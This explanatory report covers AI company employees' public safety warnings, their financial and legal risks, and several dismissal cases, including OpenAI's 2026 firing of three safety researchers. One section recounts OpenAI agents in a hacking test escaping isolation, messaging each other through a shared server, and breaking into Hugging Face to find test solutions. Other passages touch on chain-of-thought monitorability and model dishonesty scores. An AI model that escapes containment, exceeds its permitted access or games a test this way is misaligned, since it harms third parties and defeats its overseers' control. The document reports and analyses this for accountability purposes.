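# Public statements by AI company employees and their effect on safety practice

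## Who speaks out, in what form, and what counts as an effect?

Current and former employees of artificial intelligence companies sometimes warn the public about the technology these companies build, or ask for controls on it. They do so in open letters, resignation statements, social media posts, interviews, testimony and research papers. Most of these warnings concern frontier AI companies, which train models that are among the most capable of their time. These include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (Elon Musk's company, which makes the Grok chatbot).

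Employees see test results and incidents that outsiders learn of late or never, which is the main reason to listen to them. It is harder to establish whether anyone acts on what they say. Companies change their safety practices for many reasons, including new laws, accidents, bad press and a rival's example, so a warning may have had no effect on a change that followed it.

### The practices that staff try to change

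Staff demands mostly concern safety frameworks, system cards and outside evaluation. A safety framework is a company's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model has them. Many developers signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to the text reproduced in *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, the signatories, including xAI, agreed to publish a framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in France. Frameworks can set numerical limits, and xAI's Risk Management Framework (2025) required that a model answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries on an internal test about biology and chemistry before deployment.

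A system card, which some companies call a model card, is the report a company publishes with a model to describe the model's tests, risks and safeguards. At a White House meeting in July 2023, several leading companies committed to publishing such reports (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*). An outside evaluator, such as the nonprofit METR or the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), is an organisation independent of the developer that tests its models or examines its safety practice.

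These practices began as voluntary, and companies can loosen them. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades developers on safety, concluded that the largest companies had weakened key commitments while their models grew more powerful. Its highest grade was a C+, for Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). If a staff statement stops a company from weakening a commitment, that would therefore count as an effect, though outsiders would find it very hard to see.

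### Five forms of statement

The form of a statement largely determines who can sign it, what they risk by signing and how precise its demand can be.

| Form | Who can sign | Cost to the signer | What it can ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter | Serving and former staff, often of several companies; some letters allow anonymous signatures | Shared among many names, though an employer can still single people out | A general demand that every signer accepts |
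| Resignation statement | One person who is leaving | The job, and any promised shares that are not yet the employee's own | A change of course; the writer has no further say inside the company |
| Post by a serving employee | Anyone whose employer tolerates it | Standing with managers and colleagues, possibly the job | A quick and specific correction, at the employer or at a competitor |
| Testimony or court brief | People whom a legislature invites or a court admits | Legal exposure, preparation, lasting publicity | A law or a ruling |
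| Joint technical paper | Researchers with relevant expertise, usually with their employers' clearance | Mostly time | A research practice or a measurement, defined closely enough to adopt |

An open letter carries more weight as more people sign it, but its wording becomes less precise because each new signer has to agree to it. AI company staff published such a letter in July 2026. A resignation statement has one author and can be much blunter. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, he accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives", as AFP reported in The Standard (2026). Someone who gives up a salary to make a claim probably believes it, but the claim may still be false.

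Posts by current employees vary most. Some state a belief and request nothing. Mikita Balesni of OpenAI, for example, wrote in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing all humans above 10 percent. His colleague Tomek Korbak posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. OpenAI dismissed both men and a third researcher, Jasmine Wang, at the start of October, and the two sides dispute the reason. The three then published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that they urged the company to keep its promise to let third-party monitors work inside it. The letter was a departing statement with a specific demand and three signatures, so the categories overlap.

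Testimony and court briefs reach people who can compel a company to act. But a committee or a judge chooses the question, so an employee with a broad worry may have to speak to a narrow bill or a contract dispute. Staff of competing companies can most easily appear together in a joint technical paper, because publishing research is already part of their job. Such a paper can define a quantity and how to measure it, which is rare in a letter. Because employers clear these papers before publication, the papers also tend not to criticize any named company.

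None of these is a protected disclosure, which is a report of wrongdoing or danger that the law shields from retaliation if it is made to certain recipients and in certain ways. The difference lies mainly in the audience. In its 2025 framework, xAI said that it would let employees report breaches of the framework anonymously inside the company, with protection from retaliation, and that employees have whistleblower protections when they raise imminent threats to public safety with government agencies. Neither assurance would cover an employee who posted the same facts on X. Content matters too, because a forecast about human extinction does not identify a particular act or hazard that an agency could investigate.

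Outsiders know little about how the internal channels work. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) found that OpenAI was the only company it assessed that had published its full whistleblowing policy. OpenAI did so only after the press had revealed the policy's non-disparagement clauses, which forbid a person to criticise the company. Disclosures are also usually confidential, so their effects are hard to trace. A public statement leaves a dated text that anyone can compare with what the company did next.

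### The Hugging Face incident

An incident in July 2026 is the main alternative to employee statements as an explanation for much of what companies did afterwards. OpenAI was running an internal test of how well its models could attack software, and had reduced their usual refusals of hacking requests. It meant the agents under test (models that take many steps on their own, using tools) to be isolated from the internet and mostly from each other. The agents found ways to reach both, passed each other messages through a shared software server, and on 11 and 12 July broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for solutions to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its own models were responsible. OpenAI had missed several earlier warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning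 signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). METR and Redwood Research, another outside research organisation, published a 91-page analysis on 26 August. OpenAI had asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). On the same day as the analysis, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the episode a "warning shot" and described new safeguards, including tighter isolation of tests and more monitoring of chain of thought, the intermediate text in which a model works through a problem. It gave two separate reasons for the safeguards, the incident and the capabilities of OpenAI's coming Astra model, and did not give pressure from staff as a reason.

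### A ladder of effects

Some company responses to criticism are far more binding than others. It helps to rank them by how hard each would be to abandon without anyone noticing.

1. Acknowledgement: the company says publicly that the concern exists or deserves an answer. Nothing else has to change.
2. Commitment: the company promises to do something, as the Seoul signatories did in 2024.
3. Published measure: the company publishes a defined quantity, with a method for obtaining it, that people can track over time and compare with a threshold. The share of harmful requests that a model answers is an example.
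4. Measure checked by outsiders: someone independent obtains or verifies the figure and is free to report a different one.
5. Measure tied to a decision: the company binds itself to act, for instance by withholding a model, when the figure crosses a threshold.

A company can nominally reach the fifth rung without reaching the fourth, by setting a threshold for a number that only its own staff compute. Reaching the fifth rung also proves little until the threshold conflicts with the release schedule. Some staff requests, such as removing a contract term, involve no measurement, and for those the test is whether the company made a promise or changed a rule that binds it.

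### Five tests of cause

Knowing how far up the ladder a company went does not settle why it went there. Five questions help with that.

1. Did the statement ask for this change?
2. Did the change come after it?
3. Did the company cite it?
4. Was another cause sufficient?
5. Did the change last?

A "no" to either of the first two questions defeats most claims of influence. Private pressure is an exception, because staff often argue inside a company for months before they go public, and managers may act before the letter appears. On the third question, a company that credits its critics provides evidence of their influence, though the credit sometimes flatters the company. Silence is only weak evidence that critics had no effect, because few companies like to admit that public criticism made them change.

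The fourth question matters most and is the hardest to answer, because it requires judging what the company would have done anyway. Timing is the best guide, because a pressure that had been present for a year without result cannot by itself explain why a company acted in a particular week. The fifth question is more about whether a change became a practice than about who started it. If a law later requires the practice, the law may explain why it continues, whoever prompted it.

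### A worked example: xAI's missing system card

On 9 July 2025 xAI presented its Grok 4 model in a livestreamed demonstration. The day before, the company's chatbot had spread antisemitic ideas on X and called itself "MechaHitler". Musk and his team did not mention this in the demonstration, Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4* (2025) reported. xAI published no system card with the model. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, posted that there was "no system card" and no information about any tests for dangerous capabilities. In the same thread, quoted in Futurism's *Ring The Alarm*, he wrote that he had hesitated to post because he worked for a competitor. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the omission "reckless" and a break with the practice of other major developers.

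Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety and an adviser to xAI, answered that the company had tested for dangerous capabilities. He gave no results, and xAI did not respond when Nolan asked whether a model card existed. xAI published its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) and Risk Management Framework on 20 August, six weeks after the launch.

The card provided only part of what the researchers had asked for. It was the document Barak had complained was missing. Marks had also asked whether xAI did its tests properly and whether the results called for more safeguards, and the card gives some evidence on those points. xAI reported that Grok 4 scored 60 percent through its developer interface on the text questions of a virology test, against 22.1 percent for human experts, and that it had added filters against help with biological weapons as a result. It also reported a dishonesty rate of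 43 percent on MASK, a set of 1,000 questions that compares a model's answers under pressure to lie with its answers without that pressure. AI Lab Watch (2025), in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, objected that xAI relied on its safeguards without hiring or assigning anyone to attack them. The blog also found that about a week after the card came out, the model still answered a plain request for instructions to make a nerve agent, and that it stopped doing so some days later.

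The order of events also fits, since Nolan was quoting Marks's criticism by 17 July. But if Hendrycks was right, at least some of the tests predated the criticism, and the posts could at most have changed whether xAI published the results. In the card, xAI cited no critic and explained its disclosures by pointing to the general benefits of transparency for developers, governments and the public.

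The August documents had several other possible causes. xAI had signed the Seoul commitments, which included transparency about a model's risk assessments. It had also published a draft framework in early 2025 and promised an updated version within three months. AI Lab Watch noted that six months had passed by late August. xAI had therefore committed to publishing something like the August documents before Barak or Marks spoke out. These promises do not explain the timing, though, since xAI had made earlier releases under them without publishing a card.

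xAI was also under pressure over Grok's antisemitic posts. The Office of Senator Hickenlooper's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), dated 21 July, accused the company of failing to take reasonable measures against hate speech. The letter probably did not prompt the model card, because the card includes a test for political bias but none for antisemitism. The two researchers were also not the first to notice that Grok 4 lacked a model card. Willison (2025), an independent software developer, had complained about it on 10 July.

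European law fits the timing better. On 10 July the European Commission published a code of practice to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act, whose rules for general-purpose models applied from 2 August. The code's safety and security chapter applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice*. On 31 July xAI announced that it would sign that chapter, and signing gives companies some legal certainty that non-signatories lack, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Within three weeks xAI published the framework and the card on the same day, and the card described the tested versions as available to customers "including in the EU".

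The code is voluntary, however, and Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) described a two-year grace period for models already on the market, which would have covered Grok 4 if xAI was offering it in Europe before August. Even so, the code and the overdue draft together seem enough to explain the framework, and they probably explain the card too. The researchers' posts may have sped up the card or made it more complete, but the public record doesn't show how much they contributed. The case is therefore much better evidence that the posts came first than that they caused what followed.

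The practice of publishing model cards lasted, at least in name. xAI published the *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) on 26 August. In the *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) of September, it stated that it had evaluated the model's safety before release, which is closer to what the critics wanted than a card six weeks late. It published the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) in November and the *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) in April. By then it also had a legal reason to continue, and in a revised framework of December 2025 it had declared that it complied with California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The emphasis of the cards has also changed. xAI wrote in its 2026 card for Grok 4.5 that the document's primary purpose was to detail the model's capabilities, although it still reported MASK and self-harm results in the *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) that August.

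The August 2025 documents clearly reach the third rung of the ladder, but it is doubtful that they reach the fourth. In the first version of the card, xAI attributed its outside cyber testing to the UK's AISI. Within two days it removed the institute's name without notice, but kept the claim that third-party testing showed the model to be weaker than a human professional. In the framework, xAI tried to reach the fifth rung with a rule that it would deploy a model only if the model's dishonesty rate on MASK stayed below 50 percent. AI Lab Watch pointed out that Grok Code Fast 1, which xAI released the following week, scored 71.9 percent. In that model's card, xAI argued that a coding tool with weaker dangerous capabilities posed little risk, but the rule included no such exception.

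## What do employees risk when they speak?

Boaz Barak and Samuel Marks criticised xAI while they worked for its competitors. An employee who criticises their own company in the same way depends on it for a salary and shares, and sometimes for permission to stay in the country. Most of the risks come from ordinary contracts and employment law, so staff can know about them without being threatened.

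### Losing the job, or the work

Most employment in the United States is at will, which means the employer can end it at any time, for any reason or none, unless a statute or contract forbids the reason. The company does not have to explain a dismissal, so an employee who suspects retaliation has to prove the real motive. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* noted that most OpenAI staff work at will and could lose lucrative future payouts if the company dismissed them. OpenAI's whistleblowing channels also run through its legal team, which would have to defend the company if a complaint became a dispute.

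Dismissal is the most visible penalty, but a manager can also move a critic to another project or hold back a promotion. A safety researcher who loses access to unreleased models or enough computing power cannot do the job properly. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in the industry, has interviewed current and former staff of frontier AI companies. One of them, quoted in *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, expected official reporting to bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Such consequences are hard to contest because companies often reassign people for other reasons.

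Foreign staff have less time to recover from a dismissal. Many engineers in the United States hold H-1B visas, which depend on a sponsoring employer. When the job ends, the holder generally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) proposed giving international whistleblowers S visas, which the US government grants to some informants. That could help a person who takes evidence to the authorities, but probably not one who signs an open letter.

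### What a share grant adds to the price

AI companies pay their staff partly in shares that vest over several years. An employee who resigns or is dismissed usually forfeits any unvested shares.

In this invented example, a company promises a new researcher 40,000 shares at $50 each, or $2 million. The first 10,000 shares vest at month 12, and another 2,500 vest every three months until month 48. The table compares a share price that stays at $50 with one that doubles in a single step every 12 months.

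| Researcher leaves after | Shares kept | Shares lost | Loss if the price stays at $50 | Price if it doubles yearly | Loss at the doubled price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 months | 0 | 40,000 | $2.0 million | $50 | $2.0 million |
| 12 months | 10,000 | 30,000 | $1.5 million | $100 | $3.0 million |
| 24 months | 20,000 | 20,000 | $1.0 million | $200 | $4.0 million |
| 36 months | 30,000 | 10,000 | $0.5 million | $400 | $4.0 million |
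| 48 months | 40,000 | 0 | $0 | $800 | $0 |

The amount an employee could lose by speaking out falls every year if the share price is steady, but it can grow if the price rises, even though fewer shares are unvested. Between months 12 and 24, the number of unvested shares falls by a third but the price doubles, so the possible loss grows by a third. Over the following year, the two changes cancel out. After three years, the researcher still stands to lose $4 million, twice what the entire grant was worth on the first day.

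By waiting from month 11 to month 12 to speak, the researcher also secures 10,000 shares worth $1 million at the new price. That is a strong reason to delay raising a concern for a few weeks, even if the company plans to release the model in question before then.

The researcher loses this money only if they resign or the company dismisses them. Someone who puts the chance of dismissal at 10 percent after 24 months faces an expected loss of $400,000. In practice, companies often make further grants, so even long-serving staff usually have something unvested, but a new employer may make up the loss. Beri and Baker cite a claim by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that Meta had offered several of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. An employee with an offer like that can afford to leave, although a public critic may be less likely to get one.

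Vested shares can still be hard to sell. A private company's shares have no open market, so staff mostly sell them in tender offers, sales that the company arranges with investors at a set price. The company decides who may take part and how much each person may sell. In the invented example, a researcher who leaves after 36 months owns shares worth $12 million but may be unable to sell them. If the company can exclude former staff from a sale, it keeps power over them after they leave, even if it never excludes anyone.

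Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements put even vested shares at risk. Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign one, risked about $2 million, or 85 percent of his family's net worth, according to AIWI. Jacob Coxon forfeited unvested shares when he left Anthropic in 2026.

An employee who criticizes the company can also put colleagues' money at risk. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) identifies this as a particular reason for self-censorship when the whole staff benefits financially from a model's release or a rise in the company's market value.

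### Confidentiality, leak investigations and lawyers

AI company staff sign confidentiality agreements, which generally continue to bind them after they leave. The agreements protect real secrets, since a description of a training method can save a competitor months of work and details of a security weakness can help an attacker. But an employee needs specifics to make a warning believable to outsiders, and the agreement often covers those specifics. For instance, an employee would find it hard to explain why a new model design makes dangerous behaviour harder to detect if they couldn't describe the design.

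Employees may be unsure what they are allowed to say. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* raises the concern that employees might breach their contracts by talking to outside reviewers, even though the company would normally have hired those reviewers. The paper recommends that managers tell staff exactly what their legal obligations are and what they should share.

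Companies investigate suspected leaks, and their tools have improved. In early 2024 OpenAI advertised for an "insider risk investigator" whose tasks included analysing unusual activity, according to Futurism's *OpenAI Fires Researchers for Leaking Information*. AIWI reports that by February 2026 OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages, documents and email. The team used it to compare news articles containing leaks with internal communications and identify which employees had seen the leaked information. The Free Press Journal, citing the Wall Street Journal, wrote that in September 2026 OpenAI asked the three safety researchers it later dismissed to unlock their personal phones.

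A search for the source of a leak identifies everyone who had access to the leaked fact, so it casts suspicion on people who leaked nothing. It can also turn up other breaches, because few people's messages, read closely, would fully comply with a broad policy on sensitive information. The motive for a dismissal is then very hard to judge, because the company may have found a real breach but looked for it only because the employee was a critic.

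Employees can face legal costs before they speak, because they need a lawyer to work out what their contracts forbid. They can also face them without being accused of anything. A party to a lawsuit can subpoena people who are not involved in the case, who must then hand over documents or give evidence, or pay a lawyer to resist. AIWI records that OpenAI subpoenaed nonprofit groups that had criticised it. Winning in court does not necessarily repair the damage. Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety concerns at Tesla, won both of his legal cases and received about £10,000 in compensation, but he was still unemployed when AIWI published his story.

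### Gebru and Mitchell at Google

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell co-led Google's Ethical AI team. In 2020 they and several co-authors wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, including their energy use and the biases they pick up from internet text. Google managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google staff from it. She set conditions for doing so and said that if Google did not meet them, she would agree on a date to leave. She also emailed an internal group of colleagues, criticising the company's work on diversity.

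In December 2020 Google told Timnit Gebru that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect. Gebru said that Google had fired her. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, told staff that Gebru and her co-authors had submitted a paper for review only a day before its deadline and had ignored relevant research. According to AIWI, Gebru had her manager's approval before executives blocked publication. An open letter about her dismissal gathered 7,000 signatures, and AIWI says the case contributed to the creation of Google's responsible AI unit.

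Mitchell publicly criticised Google's treatment of Gebru. Google locked her out of her work account in January 2021 and dismissed her in February. The company said she had moved confidential business documents and other employees' private data out of its systems. According to press reports at the time, she had used automated scripts to search her messages for evidence of discrimination against Gebru. Mitchell said she had been trying to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's dismissal. Both accounts can be true, since Google objected to how she had gathered the material and Mitchell was explaining why she had done it.

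### Aschenbrenner and Izmailov at OpenAI

In April 2024 the press reported that OpenAI had fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner was on the superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people, and Izmailov had moved from that team to research on reasoning. OpenAI fired them after an internal investigation, but it was unclear what they had allegedly leaked, according to Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*.

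In a podcast interview that June, Aschenbrenner said he had written an internal memo about OpenAI's security and received a formal warning from human resources after he raised his concerns with the board, according to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. The memo warned that the Chinese Communist Party might steal "key algorithmic secrets". He said human resources called it "racist" and "unconstructive", and that the company later questioned him about his loyalty and searched his computer, according to Futurism's *Puppet Masters*. He had declined to sign the letter in which nearly all OpenAI staff demanded the board's resignation after it removed Altman in November 2023.

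NDTV's *The former employee was questioned by a lawyer about his views* quotes Aschenbrenner as saying that the alleged leak was a brainstorming document on preparedness, safety and security that he had sent to three outside researchers for feedback. He denied that it contained sensitive information, but said OpenAI had told him that his security warning to the board was a reason for his dismissal. In *OpenAI #8*, the blogger thezvi cautioned that this was only one side of the story and that OpenAI had not responded more than a week later. OpenAI later denied that Aschenbrenner's concerns had led to his departure.

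He admits sharing the document, so the dispute is about whether sharing it broke the rules and whether OpenAI would have dismissed a less troublesome employee for it. Both questions depend on what the document contained and what colleagues routinely sent to outsiders, and neither is publicly established. Much less is known about Izmailov's dismissal. Early reports did not connect it with any safety warning, so it is weak evidence of retaliation.

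Of these four people, only Mitchell had publicly criticised her employer in the dispute that preceded her dismissal. Gebru and Aschenbrenner lost their jobs after disagreements they had kept mostly inside the company. Gebru's concerned an internal email and a paper that Google would not clear, and Aschenbrenner's concerned a memo to the board and a document he had sent to three people.

### Finding the next job

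Many critics find work quickly, especially if they have rare technical skills. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reported. Anthropic hired him within weeks, and Izmailov later worked there. Mitchell joined Hugging Face, and Gebru founded a research institute. Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that managed $45 billion at its peak.

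But these were prominent researchers, and competitors had good reason to hire them. Beri and Baker describe the AI industry as tight-knit, which may make the social consequences of speaking out worse. An employee who thinks all AI companies should stop has fewer places to apply than one who accuses a single company of carelessness. Beri and Baker studied 30 well-known whistleblowers from many industries and found that speaking out harmed the careers of 43 to 57 percent and helped those of 17 to 30 percent.

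Some critics keep their jobs. Neel Nanda signed the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter while working at Google DeepMind, and AIWI's collection of cases still listed him as working there. Even the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 wrote that before their dismissal they could "raise safety concerns and disagree openly", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

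Formal policies have also improved. Four companies told the Future of Life Institute that their whistleblowing policies protect people who report in good faith, even if they are not certain that a violation has occurred (*Indicator Whistleblowing policies*, 2025). The nonprofit AIWI called OpenAI's revised policy the most comprehensive of any frontier AI company (*OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy*, 2026).

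### What surveys can show about fear

AI employees' concern about safety is easier to document than their fear of speaking about it. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) covers a report for the US government that described serious worry inside leading AI companies as early as March 2024.

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) summarises a survey by Movchan Agency from October 2026. Some 82 percent of the AI workers surveyed said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky, and 54 percent said this had happened more than once. Asked why, 42 percent cited fear of an industry blacklist and 40 percent cited fear of losing equity or vesting.

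These numbers are weaker evidence than the headline suggests. The question covered concerns about a system's capability or accuracy as well as safety, so a person who said nothing about an exaggerated product claim would count among the 82 percent. "AI workers" is also a much wider group than the staff of frontier AI companies, and silence in a meeting differs from silence in public, where the stakes are usually higher. The survey suggests that money and reputation both matter to people who stay quiet, but it can't be used to estimate how many safety researchers at OpenAI or Anthropic are afraid to speak.

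AIWI's interviews cover a more relevant population. Many of the insiders it spoke to did not know, understand or trust their company's reporting system, and one found it uncomfortable even to ask about the procedures. But people who agree to talk to a whistleblower organisation are probably more worried than their colleagues.

AIWI and Coventry University have since designed an anonymous survey that asks staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta what stops people from speaking up. To protect respondents, every question is optional, including the one about their employer. The designers screen out impostors with trivia that only industry insiders should know. Anonymity should encourage frank answers, but it makes it harder to check who replied or to compare companies. As with the interviews, people who take part may differ from those who don't.

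### Why the known cases give no rate of retaliation

Beri and Baker found retaliation in 57 percent of their 30 cases, or 67 percent if every unclear case is counted as retaliation. They drew the cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers, and dismissal helps to make a whistleblower famous, so these figures do not measure the risk facing an employee at an AI company. Beri and Baker acknowledge this bias. Their cases also end in 2020.

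Counts of press reports can greatly overstate how often employees face retaliation for speaking. Suppose 200 employees raise a serious concern and the company dismisses 10 of them for it. If the press reports all 10 dismissals but only 10 of the 190 cases in which nothing bad happened, half of the reported cases will involve retaliation, although the true rate is 5 percent.

Even the 5 percent retaliation rate among people who spoke would be a poor guide to the risk for the 800 who said nothing. Perhaps they stayed silent because they had more hostile managers, or visas that made dismissal more dangerous. If so, the rate would understate their risk, just as a company where everyone is too frightened to speak would record no retaliation.

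AIWI's collection has similar limits. Its staff reviewed more than 70 cases and published 22, of which 16 involved anonymous disclosures to journalists within about a year. All six named cases led to some change at the company, but complaints that achieved nothing are much less likely to appear in such a collection. AIWI did not ask the companies to corroborate its accounts.

Measuring how often speaking up harms employees would require a record of every concern staff raise and what happens to each person over the following years, including changes in role and pay. Companies could compile much of this for concerns raised through their own channels. AIWI has campaigned for them to publish data on how those channels perform, which no major AI company was doing when the campaign launched.

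## Were three OpenAI safety researchers dismissed for speaking out?

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang around 1 October 2026. The public record is unusually full because both sides made statements and reporters later reconstructed the leak inquiry that preceded the dismissals. But OpenAI has never disclosed what information it believes the three mishandled, so outsiders cannot say for certain whether it dismissed them for a breach or for criticizing the company.

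*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the letter Korbak, Wang and Balesni published on 8 October, describes the safety work each of them did. Korbak and Balesni worked on monitorability, which is how far an observer can tell from a model's chain of thought what the model is doing and why. Korbak was also METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Balesni took part in that investigation. Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, and coined the term "pacing" for deliberately controlling the speed of AI development.

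### From the September posts to the dismissals

All three had recently expressed alarm on X, in posts that thezvi collected. Balesni gave his estimate of the risk of extinction alongside a proposal that companies avoid "neuralese", reasoning inside a model in a form people cannot read. Wang wrote that it was hard to overstate the danger of speeding towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, and gave this as her reason for signing the July letter from AI company staff. Korbak's post about OpenAI was more general, but he had also been among the more outspoken people there about how hard its new Astra model was to monitor.

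The argument about monitoring had started inside OpenAI earlier, in the summer, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. It began when Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid more opaque model designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal OpenAI channel with two dozen members, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal, which he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He says that OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he then gave Greenblatt a copy without company secrets.

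Korbak, by contrast, dealt with Greenblatt because METR had hired Greenblatt to help analyse the records of the Hugging Face incident. Korbak communicated with him on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Korbak had also complained inside OpenAI that METR would not get enough access.

On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki publicly called the report "confused". Within weeks OpenAI told staff it was investigating the leak, and its security team called in Balesni, Korbak, Wang and others. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. The investigators examined the three researchers' personal phones and found that some of the three had set their Signal messages with Greenblatt to disappear.

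A week later OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them. Korbak wrote in a post, reproduced by The Indian Express (2026), that a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building. The Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October. OpenAI did not name the three, but one of the Journal's reporters then did, according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*.

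### The letter and OpenAI's reply

The three addressed their letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. They asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators, keep its models monitorable and support open discussion between its safety researchers and outsiders. They also asked OpenAI to clarify how employees may work with outside safety organisations and to share the letter widely among staff.

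OpenAI had seen the letter before the public did. On 7 October, a research leader wrote in a staff memo that the company "strongly" agreed with the recommendations and did not dismiss people for raising concerns, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI's public reply on 9 October repeated this denial. Its research leaders also wrote that the inquiry had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". They did not describe the breach, explaining that OpenAI generally kept employment matters private and that a public back and forth would not resolve anything.

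OpenAI told NPR that the three researchers had violated policies more than once, and that the mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Forlini (2026) reported that OpenAI claimed to have found a pattern of misconduct but did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident.

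### The reasons each researcher heard

The three say that OpenAI never explained in writing what they had mishandled. The newsletter Understanding AI compared their posts and found that the three reported different reasons for their dismissals.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer | OpenAI's public comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job | The mishandling went beyond work with an outside evaluation group |
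| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as a hint that he had leaked company secrets | He never shared company secrets | Many OpenAI researchers already work productively with such organisations |
| Wang | Accessing an executive's email | OpenAI gave her the access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked; she opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it within minutes | The company had no problem with the access itself |

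Different reasons are not suspicious in themselves, since three people can break three different rules. But OpenAI's comment on Wang is puzzling, because she says the email access was the only reason she heard, while a spokeswoman told the Journal that the access was not the problem. OpenAI may have objected to something Wang did with the access, but she denies sharing the email's contents, and OpenAI has not publicly accused her of doing so.

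### What the two sides agree on

Neither side disputes that the three had criticised OpenAI's direction, or that the company had tolerated this before. OpenAI wrote that it had "championed their voices". Both sides also link the dismissals to the use of Signal. Balesni and Korbak say OpenAI's leaders cited their disappearing messages as a reason. The company's spokeswoman said that OpenAI had not approved Signal, but that using the app was not the sole reason for the dismissals, which implies that it was one reason.

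OpenAI and the three researchers disagree about whether anyone shared confidential information. All three deny sharing any outside the company, and they deny being The Information's source. In the letter, they wrote that Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them (Scripps News, 2026). According to Engadget, they also said they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and top executives. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while the researchers say they acted within the working norms of the time and that those norms then changed.

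OpenAI has not said which policies it means, what the further breach of trust was, or whether it believes any of the three spoke to The Information. It is also unclear what the information was about. The Journal reported that OpenAI suspected a leak about the internal designs of its models. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which would normally mean the computing systems that train and run the models. A leak about infrastructure might help an attacker or a competitor but would have little to do with the researchers' safety campaign.

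### Retaliation, breach of policy, or both

The September posts probably did not motivate the dismissals, although they are the most visible possible motive for retaliation. The leak to The Information was enough on its own to start an inquiry. Public dissent was also common at OpenAI, where 394 employees had signed the July letter, and the company did not respond with mass dismissals.

The researchers themselves put more weight on what they did inside the company. Korbak believes OpenAI dismissed him because he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' thinking. Balesni wrote that all three were pressing for industry-wide commitments on this, which required talking to outsiders every day. This explanation fits the evidence better. The leaked story was about a design feature of the kind they opposed, and OpenAI removed three leading advocates of limits on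 such designs in one set of meetings. It would also explain why OpenAI dismissed Wang, whose alleged offence had no obvious connection with Greenblatt.

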